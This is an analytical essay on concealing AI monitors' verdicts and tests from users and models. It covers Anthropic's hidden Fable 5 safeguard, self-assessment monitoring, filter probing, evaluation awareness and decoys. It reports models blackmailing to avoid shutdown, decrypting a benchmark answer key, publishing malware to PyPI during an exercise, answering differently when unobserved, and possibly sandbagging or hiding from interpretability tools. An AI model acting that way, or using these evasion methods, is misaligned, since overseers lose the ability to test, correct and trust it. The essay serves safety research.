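| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

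OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The team extracted the final layers of only ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The recovered weights were almost identical to the real ones, except that the internal numbers were mixed together in a way no outsider could fully undo.

The final layer is a small part of a model. The researchers also tested their method on LLaMA 65B, whose weights are available for comparison. Its final layer holds about 262 million of its 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The share is larger in smaller models, at nearly 2 per cent for LLaMA 7B. The attack on OpenAI's models did not reveal their other layers or anything about how they were trained. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a web summary with the same title as the paper, answers "Probably not" when asked whether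 anyone could extend the attack to a whole model, because the method fails at the first nonlinear step. In the paper, the researchers see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer.

The team had discovered the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. It notified the companies in December. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted customers' ability to combine the setting that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens with the one that reports probabilities. The attack is still possible without the combination but costs about ten times as much, so extracting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's final layer would cost roughly $20,000. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores, so its models weren't vulnerable.

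An attack of this kind is also easy to notice. Extracting ada's final layer took up to 20 million queries, all sent to OpenAI's servers.

A model's width still meets neither condition for a good secret, since customers could extract it and OpenAI could not change it without altering the model. Smaller details also still leak. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 reported probabilities from a single request reveal the number format a model uses to compute its scores. Their method worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

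A monitor on a server can reveal much less than these models do, because it doesn't need to report probabilities. If customers see only whether it blocked a message, they learn at most one bit per message. A network the size of NeuralHash, stored at 16 bits per parameter, contains about 29 million bits, so copying it exactly from yes-or-no answers would take at least 29 million messages, or eleven months at one per second.

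However, someone trying to get past a monitor doesn't need an exact copy of it and may need only one wording that gets through. If they can vary their message so that its score rises steadily, ten yes-or-no answers can locate the monitor's cut-off to within a thousandth of the range of scores. The company can make this harder by hiding the verdict, as long as the reply doesn't change in any other way the sender can notice.

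## Invisible safeguards in Claude and ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026

A company that wants to hide its verdicts cannot refuse to answer the messages it flags, because a refusal reveals the verdict to the sender. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it instead had the model give worse answers to one kind of request without telling the customer. Within two days the company had apologised and begun to make the safeguard visible. OpenAI had faced a similar dispute over ChatGPT in September 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic was also separately using hidden verdicts that did not affect the answers.

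### Weaker answers without notice

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier AI. Customers could see when the safeguards for the first three had acted.

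Anthropic had different plans for the fourth. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the original passage, in which the company wrote that users would not see this safeguard and that Fable 5 would not hand their requests to another model. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective, by methods such as these:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal numbers, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction
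- attaching a small set of extra weights that Anthropic had trained for the purpose.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Those organisations could have been affected often. If a thousandth of all organisations sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30 per cent of their requests. Companies that build language models probably send more than the average customer, which would lower this share. The estimate includes both the requests Anthropic meant to catch and any it caught by mistake, so it isn't an error rate.

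Anthropic described the safeguard in the first version of the card, on the day of the release, so some press reports were wrong to call it undocumented. The mistake is understandable, because the company rewrote the description on 11 June, and the card's section on new safeguards now covers only the visible version. The list of changes and a section on the model's welfare still mention the earlier one. The card is also more than 300 pages long, and few customers will have read it.

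Anthropic therefore disclosed that the check existed and roughly how it worked, but hid its results. A rival laboratory could learn from the card that Fable 5 might give it poor answers, but not which answers were poor because of the check.

### Anthropic's reasons and its retreat

Anthropic wrote in the card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms wouldn't stop people willing to break them. These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted a safeguard, but not why it wanted the safeguard to be invisible.

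When Anthropic withdrew the safeguard, it explained why it had kept it hidden. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because customers can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, the company said, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

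Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and requests for help with training a frontier model score at least 90. If customers can see every block, they can reword such a request until it scores 20 points lower and still get a useful answer. The company then has to set the cut-off at about 70, which also blocks some ordinary programming questions. If customers don't know that the classifier has acted, they have no reason to reword their requests, so the company can leave the cut-off at 90.

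Anthropic describes the same trade-off in a post about Fable 5's other classifiers. It uses the term "safety margin" for the zone between the requests it wants to stop and the ones it lets through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the classifiers would block more harmless requests.

Anthropic's argument holds only while customers behave as if they don't know about the safeguard. Rival laboratories were its main targets, and they could learn from the card that it existed. That gave them a reason to reword their requests even without seeing a verdict, although they would have had to guess which rewordings worked.

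People objected quickly, and Willison describes a huge outcry. The policy could have "sabotaged" AI researchers, according to the headline of the WIRED article by Maxwell Zeff that he links to. A deliberately weakened answer can set a researcher back much more than a refusal, because he may build on the answer for weeks before he finds the mistake, or never find it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the measure one of its "competitive use safeguards", and customers who can't see when a safeguard is applied can't judge whether it serves safety or holds back competitors.

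Anthropic told WIRED that it had made the wrong trade-off. It now handles these requests like those about cybersecurity and biology. In its apps, the request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user gets a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to have another model answer automatically. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

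The visible version produces more false positives. Anthropic acknowledges in the revised card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, and promises to improve precision later. The card contains no new estimate of the affected traffic to compare with the earlier 0.03 per cent.

Visible safeguards can still be strong. The verdicts of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers had been visible from the start. After tests by its own staff, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside bug hunters, Anthropic concluded that breaking the classifiers was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic's own judgement is therefore consistent with its explanation that invisibility mainly saved time.

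### Could a rival have noticed?

Anthropic kept the invisible safeguard too briefly for anyone to publish a test of it. We can still estimate how well it would have stayed hidden, using the same kind of calculation as for a check that delays replies.

Suppose a laboratory gives Fable 5 programming tasks that a computer can mark automatically. The model normally solves a share *p₁* of them, and the safeguard reduces this to *p₂*. The laboratory compares restricted tasks with equally hard tasks on a permitted subject. It needs about

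n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks of each kind. If it accepts a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error, both z values are again 1.645.

| Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Tasks needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | about 27 |
| 80% | 60% | about 110 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,500 |

A safeguard is hard to notice only if it does little damage to the answers, so the customer still gets most of the help he wanted. Running even 1,500 tasks is not a great burden for a company that trains language models, since such companies routinely test models on thousands.

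This test would be harder to run in practice than the table suggests. The laboratory might struggle to find permitted tasks of the same difficulty, and advice about designing a training run can't be graded automatically. The laboratory would learn only that the safeguard existed and how strong it was on average. To find out whether the safeguard had made a particular answer worse, it would need to submit the same request many times, with and without the safeguard. Individual university researchers would probably never run such a test, though they would be among the people the safeguard affected by mistake.

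### ChatGPT changes models in the middle of a conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after they protested. In September, people who had chosen GPT-4o, many of whom were attached to its manner, began to notice, without using statistics, that some of its replies sounded different. They found that the replies changed when they wrote about their feelings. Some looked through the technical data that accompanied the replies in their browsers and found the name of another model.

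OpenAI had announced the plan in a blog post on 2 September, writing that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those that showed signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. But it didn't tell users when it did this. At the end of the month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that the company was testing a new safety system that might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional subjects. He said that the system decided separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

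OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public beforehand that such a system existed or soon would, but neither told users when it was acting. OpenAI's system was easier to detect because it replaced a model that customers knew well with another one. Anthropic's safeguard would have altered the same model only on a narrow range of technical subjects, where customers have less sense of how a good answer should sound.

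OpenAI also had less to gain from concealment. A person in distress is not trying to defeat the monitor for gain, although some users did try to avoid the switch because they disliked it. A notice might embarrass or upset someone by telling him that a computer has classified him as distressed, which is a reason to word it carefully. It is hard to see what security OpenAI lost by letting people ask which model was answering, though users would have to suspect something before they asked.

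### Self-assessment: an unchanged answer and a hidden verdict

Anthropic's other hidden check doesn't change the answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by a team at the company (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), described it in October 2026. Anthropic had been using it since June. The team includes Nicholas Carlini, whose earlier work on adversarial examples supplied the two conditions for a good secret.

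After Claude has replied, the system adds a short instruction that asks it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records five things:

1. whether the user seems to have asked for something harmful
2. what kind of harm it involves
3. how urgently a person should look at it
4. whether Claude refused
5. a one-sentence explanation.

The user doesn't see the hidden exchange. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the exchange also stays out of the rest of the conversation, so it can't influence Claude's later replies. The assessment begins only when the reply is complete, so a user should learn little from timing Claude's replies.

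The method needs little extra computing because it reuses intermediate results still in memory from processing the conversation. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. 凤凰网 puts the extra computing at less than 2 per cent, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. The stronger classifier is itself a language model that follows written instructions, so these figures measure how closely one model agrees with another. Misuse that both models miss doesn't lower the 78 per cent figure. Both could easily miss the same kind of misuse, because Claude learned to write the assessments from examples written by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.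 凤凰网 lists the teacher model's blind spots among the method's weaknesses.

More capable models seem to do better. 凤凰网 reports that, among four models of different sizes, the smallest found about 16 per cent of the violations and the largest 96 per cent, again with 1 per cent false positives. This was presumably a different test from the one on which Fable 5 scored 78 per cent. Claude still found 80 to 90 per cent or more of the fraud even after the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data.

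Anthropic groups flags by organisation every day and passes on the accounts with several serious ones, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent is less of a problem than it would be if the company acted on single conversations. As with the eavesdropper's classifiers, most flags are false alarms when the target is rare: if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, only about 7 per cent of the flags are right. If errors are independent, a customer who has 20 harmless conversations in a day has about a one in 1,000 chance of three or more false flags, while someone with only five harmful conversations has a 93 per cent chance of at least three correct flags.

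Mistakes are probably not independent of each other, since a security researcher who studies malicious software all day may trigger the same one repeatedly. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this, because 凤凰网 reports that an administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction specifying which work is legitimate.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One API customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the American centre that handles such cases. In September the company also stopped a group that was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the check can detect misuse, but they provide little evidence about the value of hiding it, since a customer who breaks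 the rules 100,000 times from one account does not seem worried about being monitored.

### What an attacker learns from being blocked

Self-assessment works much less well as a barrier. When the researchers let it block messages in real time, attackers' success rate fell from 79 per cent without it to 54 per cent, 凤凰网 reports. The site says that a block shows attackers what triggered it, so they can try other versions until one gets through. This explanation is plausible, but it may be the reporter's own.

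The 54 per cent figure applies to a version that blocks messages, which lets the attacker see its verdicts. The system Anthropic runs blocks nothing. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* calls it passive monitoring and notes that Anthropic relies on its other, real-time safeguards to stop harmful replies. The hidden version by itself therefore leaves an attacker's chance of getting an answer at 79 per cent. Its benefit comes afterwards, when someone at Anthropic looks at the attacker's account.

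A hypothetical filter can illustrate how much an attacker loses if he can't see the verdict. The filter depends on ten features of a message, each of which can take two forms, and only one of the 1,024 combinations gets past.

| What the sender sees | What he needs to find the gap |
|---|---|
| A score that rises with each correct feature | About 10 messages, as he can fix one feature at a time |
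| Only whether the filter blocked the message | About 512 messages on average |
| Only whether his account is still open the next day | About 512 accounts for one day each |
| Nothing | He can't tell when he has found it |

Real filters have more than one gap. With 20 gaps among the 1,024 combinations, the sender in the second row would need about 49 messages. But the order of the rows stays the same, and the defender gains most by switching from a verdict on every message to one on every account.

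The third row matters because a company that acts on its hidden verdicts reveals them. If it closes an account, the owner knows it has flagged something. The owner doesn't know which message led to the closure, and has to find another account before trying again. The company can make the owner less sure by waiting before it acts or by reviewing accounts in an unpredictable order, but the misuse continues while it waits.

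Hiding the verdict therefore helps most against people who need many answers over a long period, such as the scammers Anthropic stopped. It does nothing against someone who needs only one dangerous answer and is willing to lose the account, so Anthropic uses visible, blocking classifiers for biological weapons, even though a persistent customer can learn from them. Fable 5's original safeguard was meant to withhold help immediately without giving the customer a clear sign.

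Hiding a monitor's verdicts also doesn't make up for poor judgement. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that someone who has tricked Claude into cooperating may have tricked the assessor too, because both are the same model. A small separate classifier understands less but has not taken part in the conversation. Similarly, a model that deceives its user could also write a false report. Customers can also talk to the model that judges them as much as they like. They don't see its verdicts, but they can learn its views, which puts them in a better position than if Anthropic used a model they couldn't access.

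### Has anyone measured the effect of concealment?

No published test seems to isolate the effect of hiding the monitor's verdict from users. The fall from 79 to 54 per cent comes from comparing a monitor that blocks with no monitor, and attackers could see the monitor's verdicts. The 78 and 94 per cent figures measure how well the monitor recognises misuse, and would be the same if Anthropic showed every user the result.

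Figures on repeated attacks are somewhat more relevant. VentureBeat reports results on prompt injection from an Anthropic system card of February 2026. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent tested operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

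Repeated attempts clearly help an attacker, but less than one might expect. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86 per cent of the time, which is higher than the success rate after 200 attempts. Some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others, so trying again often failed. An attacker who learned from each failure might have done better than one who didn't, but the figures don't separate the two.

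A proper test would use the same classifier for everyone and randomly assign one pool of attackers to three groups. When the classifier flagged a request, the first group would get an open refusal, the second a deliberately weakened answer, and the third a normal answer while the system silently recorded the flag. The researchers would measure how much harmful help each group obtained before the company would have closed its accounts. They would also need to tell some attackers in each group how the monitor works. Otherwise they could not separate the effect of hiding the monitor's verdicts from the effect of hiding its existence.

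Anthropic may have the data for a rougher comparison, because self-assessment ran for about four months before the company described it publicly. If careful misusers changed their behaviour after October, self-assessment should have caught a smaller share of known offenders from then on. However, other things also changed in those months, including the models, and Anthropic has not published the figures.

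### Errors that nobody can report

When a visible safeguard makes a mistake, the person affected can complain. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and an invisible safeguard weakens the answers to 0.03 per cent of them, or 30,000. If it is wrong in one case in twenty, 1,500 answers a day are weakened by mistake, and the users can't report the error because they don't know the safeguard acted. The company has to find these mistakes itself, with the same classifiers and staff that made them, and it can't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that the safeguard is accurate.

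The safeguard damages trust even among people it doesn't affect, though unevenly. Suppose 5 per cent of Fable 5's answers are bad anyway, and the safeguard spoils half of the answers it touches. If it touches 0.03 per cent of a customer's requests, it causes about one in 330 of the bad answers he gets, and he can reasonably ignore it. At an organisation where it touches 30 per cent of requests, it causes about four bad answers in five. Researchers there couldn't treat a failed answer as evidence about either their idea or the model. Anyone who published a comparison of Fable 5 with other models on such tasks would also have measured the effects of the safeguard.

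Self-assessment avoids this problem because a false flag doesn't change the answer, but the flag can have other consequences. Business Today reports that the system collects no additional data but that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. Users can't contest a flag they never see. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has not published its threshold for doing so. Brinsa is a consultant, and his post does not connect either report with self-assessment. A published threshold might help some people stay just below it, but without one, innocent users can't know what might get their conversations reported to the police.

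Outsiders also lose the chance to test hidden safeguards. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* complains of having no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems and calls for much more thorough study of how well such systems withstand attack. O'Shei argues that a check only Anthropic can read gives no independent evidence to businesses that use Claude and have to show that they follow the rules. He expects them to add fixed controls of their own that the model can't bypass.

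Anyone with an account can run at least a simple check on a visible safeguard. Since June 2026, customers have been able to send Fable 5 a thousand ordinary programming questions and count how many go to Opus. If none do, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for such questions is below about 0.3 per cent. They can't run the same check on the 1 per cent false-positive rate that Anthropic reports for self-assessment, so they have to trust the company's figure.

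## Concealed tests that the tested model recognises

Anthropic can hide a verdict from a customer by leaving the answer unchanged. Hiding a test from the model that takes it is harder, because the model has to read the test. Before AI companies release a model, they place it in invented situations and watch what it does. For example, they may give it a fictional company's emails and see whether it misuses what it finds. Such a behavioural test is a monitoring channel that works only if the model can't tell it from real use, because otherwise the testers learn only how the model behaves when it thinks they are watching.

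Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this. The adversary here is the monitored model itself, which can find clues in the text it receives without needing a leak or repeated queries. It also doesn't need a plan to deceive, because training may have taught it to behave especially well in situations that look like tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real situations of some kind. It recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will then see misbehaviour in a share (1 − a)r of their tests. If they run 180 tests and see none, the upper limit they can put on *r* with 95 per cent confidence depends on *a*:

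| Tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Upper limit on *r* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 90 | 3.3% |
| 71% | about 52 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 9 | 28% |
| All | 0 | no limit |

The share *a* can change during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a training run. By the formula above, such a rise would make a model appear to misbehave about a fifth less often, even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

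### The blackmail experiment

According to Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, researchers reported in 2025 that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a user in staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened the executive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). This could mean that Sonnet 4.5 is better behaved or that it is better at recognising the test.

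Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for an answer inside the model. After each of its layers, a language model holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token. The researchers measured how a small change to this list would alter the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later tokens:

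J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

A tool called the Jacobian lens multiplies *h* by J, then applies the model's usual last step to score every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest scores go to words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, though it may never produce them. Early in the blackmail scenario, before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens picked out "fake" and "fictional". It picked out "leverage" when the model read about the affair and "survival" when it read about the shutdown.

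Each token corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, so the researchers could suppress a word by removing its direction. For a single direction *v* of length 1, this means replacing *h* with *h − (h·v)v*. They chose 28 words and word fragments that suggested a staged situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their directions at every token in the model's middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the suppression.

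| | Normal | With the words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If blackmail were equally likely in both conditions and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall among the suppressed runs about once in 10,000 times. Sonnet 4.5 still refused in most of the suppressed runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

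Alternatively, the suppression might have disrupted the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests, since removing 28 directions throughout a long text is a crude intervention. The researchers could have checked this by suppressing 28 unrelated words to the same degree. They report no such control for the blackmail result, although they use similar controls in other experiments.

The suppressed words also have more than one use. In another case in the same paper, "fake" and "fraud" appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 passed off a subagent's approval as a human's. Suppressing "fake" might therefore weaken both a model's suspicion that a situation is staged and its sense that it is acting dishonestly.

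In about 52 of the normal runs, Sonnet 4.5 didn't write that it was in a test, and it still blackmailed nobody. If unaware models attempted blackmail 7 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be only about 2 per cent. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test in those runs without mentioning it, which would fit the lens results. Otherwise, the suppression probably did more than remove its awareness of the test.

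The model's reasoning supports the researchers' account to some extent. With the words suppressed, it treated the shutdown as a real threat, and it generally gave coherent moral reasons when it refused. A merely confused model would probably not have reasoned so well. Recognising the test therefore probably prevented some blackmail, but the 7 per cent isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, though it has published code for using the lens on other models.

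### A model that identified its exam

Recognition can also affect tests of ability. BrowseComp, a benchmark for comparing models, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this benchmark and obtained the protected answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

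In a revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 "unintended solutions" from a run in which several copies of the model worked together. Some of these may not have involved recognising the test. When Anthropic reran the 11 problems without the leaks, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

The effect on the score was tiny, but the case shows that an answer key has little protection once a capable model knows which test it is taking. A benchmark's answers are also a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because replacing them requires writing new questions.

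OpenAI has described models that looked for the solutions to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI did not explicitly conclude that these models had recognised the test.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public repository of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it.

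Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later took the outputs the model had received from other computers and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent that way. It had explained 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

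In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

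Suspecting a test seems to have made Claude behave better in the blackmail scenario, but in the cybersecurity exercise it gave Claude a reason, or at least an excuse, to behave worse. This may be because the two situations seem to call for different behaviour. A model that suspects a test of its ethics can pass by refusing, but in a hacking exercise its task is to attack, and attacking a simulated computer harms nobody. Testers therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

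### What models may know about their oversight

Kumari writes that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic extends this concern to monitoring in general, which models may also understand better than researchers believe. If they do, Anthropic has less reason to be confident that models can't exploit gaps in it.

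The September assessment contains a little related evidence. Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask whether the model's actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Its answers therefore depended partly on who it thought would see them, although Anthropic doesn't regard the effect as large.

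The risk report also discusses sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. A model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because a person told it to. A model that scores low on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore still have them.

Anthropic and one of its critics disagree about how much this weakens the evidence that a model is safe. In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic rated its own safety less favourably than it had in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company still argues that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the damage could be considerable, and much greater if the model is dangerously misaligned.

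His second point matters because the test is meant to find dangerous models, and these have the most to gain from recognising it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and safe models always pass. If dangerous models pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if dangerous models recognise nine tests in ten and always pass those, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9 per cent. Knowing how often ordinary models recognise the test doesn't help the testers work out which case they are in.

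### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make the tests more realistic, which Gurnee and colleagues tried with Opus 4.6. They measured its evaluation awareness by how strongly the lens picked out "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. They then rewrote the prompts in eleven sets of tests to read like real use, without changing the underlying tasks. The average awareness score fell for all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically significant for eight.

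They also compared 16 sets of tests against conversations and programming sessions from Anthropic's own staff. Twelve sets scored higher than the programming sessions, and ten scored higher than the conversations. The blackmail scenario and BrowseComp were among the highest. By this measure, a few tests already looked no more artificial to the model than ordinary work. The measure is crude, however, because the word "fictional" might also appear in a real conversation about novels.

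Another approach is to build tests from records of real use. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Such tests should be less contrived than a story about an executive's affair, but someone still has to supply what happens after the test diverges from the transcript. When Anthropic reran parts of the cybersecurity incidents, another Claude model often simulated the outside computers. The company warns that these responses can't perfectly reproduce the originals.

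Transcripts also cover only situations that have already arisen. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to do so only after they had written that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their results can't show what they would do on real systems.

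If developers make tests indistinguishable from real use, a model in real use also can't tell whether it is being tested. Developers might welcome this uncertainty if it encourages good behaviour, much as telling intruders about decoys can deter them. But a model that concludes it is being tested, as Mythos 5 did, will treat real computers as part of a game.

### Reading the model's internal state

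Testers could instead accept that a model will sometimes recognise a test. They could try to detect when it does and give less weight to its good behaviour in those runs. They would need a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes, since it may recognise a test without saying so.

The lens could provide such a measure. Gurnee and colleagues compared its scores with the results of natural-language autoencoders, a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into sentences but needs more computation. The autoencoders flagged signs of unspoken awareness at 198 of about 94,000 points in test transcripts. If we pick one flagged point and one unflagged point at random, the lens gives the flagged point the higher score about 85 per cent of the time.

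That is much better than guessing but not good enough for a reliable alarm. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the 198 points will also catch about 7 per cent of the others. More than 98 per cent of the alarms would be at points the autoencoders had not flagged. The autoencoders can also be wrong, so the comparison shows only how well the two tools agree.

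A model may also be able to hide from the lens. Anthropic found that Claude can partly control which words are active when asked to. Telling Claude not to think of something made the word for it less active than telling Claude to think of it, but far more active than not mentioning it at all. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the processing that the lens can read. And if a company trained a model to score low on awareness, the model might still recognise tests but learn to hide this from the lens.

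### Arguments that don't need a secret test

Anthropic also intends to maintain arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests. Kumari gives monitoring after release as an example. Because this monitoring covers real use, it doesn't depend on the model mistaking an invented situation for a real one. It can also capture situations that the testers never thought of.

Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation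 can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

A monitor also has to be running, and someone has to act on what it finds. Thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice its own incidents until it carried out a review after the trouble at OpenAI. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, but it missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August.

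In the risk report, Anthropic also argues that recognising a test would not be enough for a model to carry out a harmful plan unnoticed. The model would need to reason without writing its thoughts down and to misbehave only at well-chosen moments, and Anthropic says its models are bad at such things. Thezvi thinks this is probably true for now, but he objects that the evidence comes from tests too. A model with strong hidden abilities might recognise those tests and conceal them.

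Physical and technical barriers avoid this circularity. Anthropic believes that the cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the test environments from the internet as intended. An isolated network protects outside computers whether or not the model knows it is being tested, so unlike a disguised test, it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement. But isolation doesn't help once customers give the model work that requires the internet.

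## Decoys, hidden trackers and random checks

A disguised test stops working once the model recognises it. Other kinds of monitoring can work even when everyone knows about them, as long as one detail stays secret. A company can announce that some computers on its network are decoys without saying which ones. Car thieves can know that some cars carry a hidden tracker, and an AI company can publish the share of conversations its staff read. Researchers have tested decoys on professional hackers and measured how trackers affect car theft, while the value of random reading can mostly be calculated.

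### Decoys among real computers

A decoy is a fake computer that an organisation puts on its network to detect intruders and waste their time. Employees have no reason to connect to it, so a connection is a good sign of an intruder. Specialists disagreed about whether decoys needed to be secret. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey which concluded that decoys work much better when intruders don't know about them. Other researchers expected that warning intruders about decoys would make them suspect traps everywhere.

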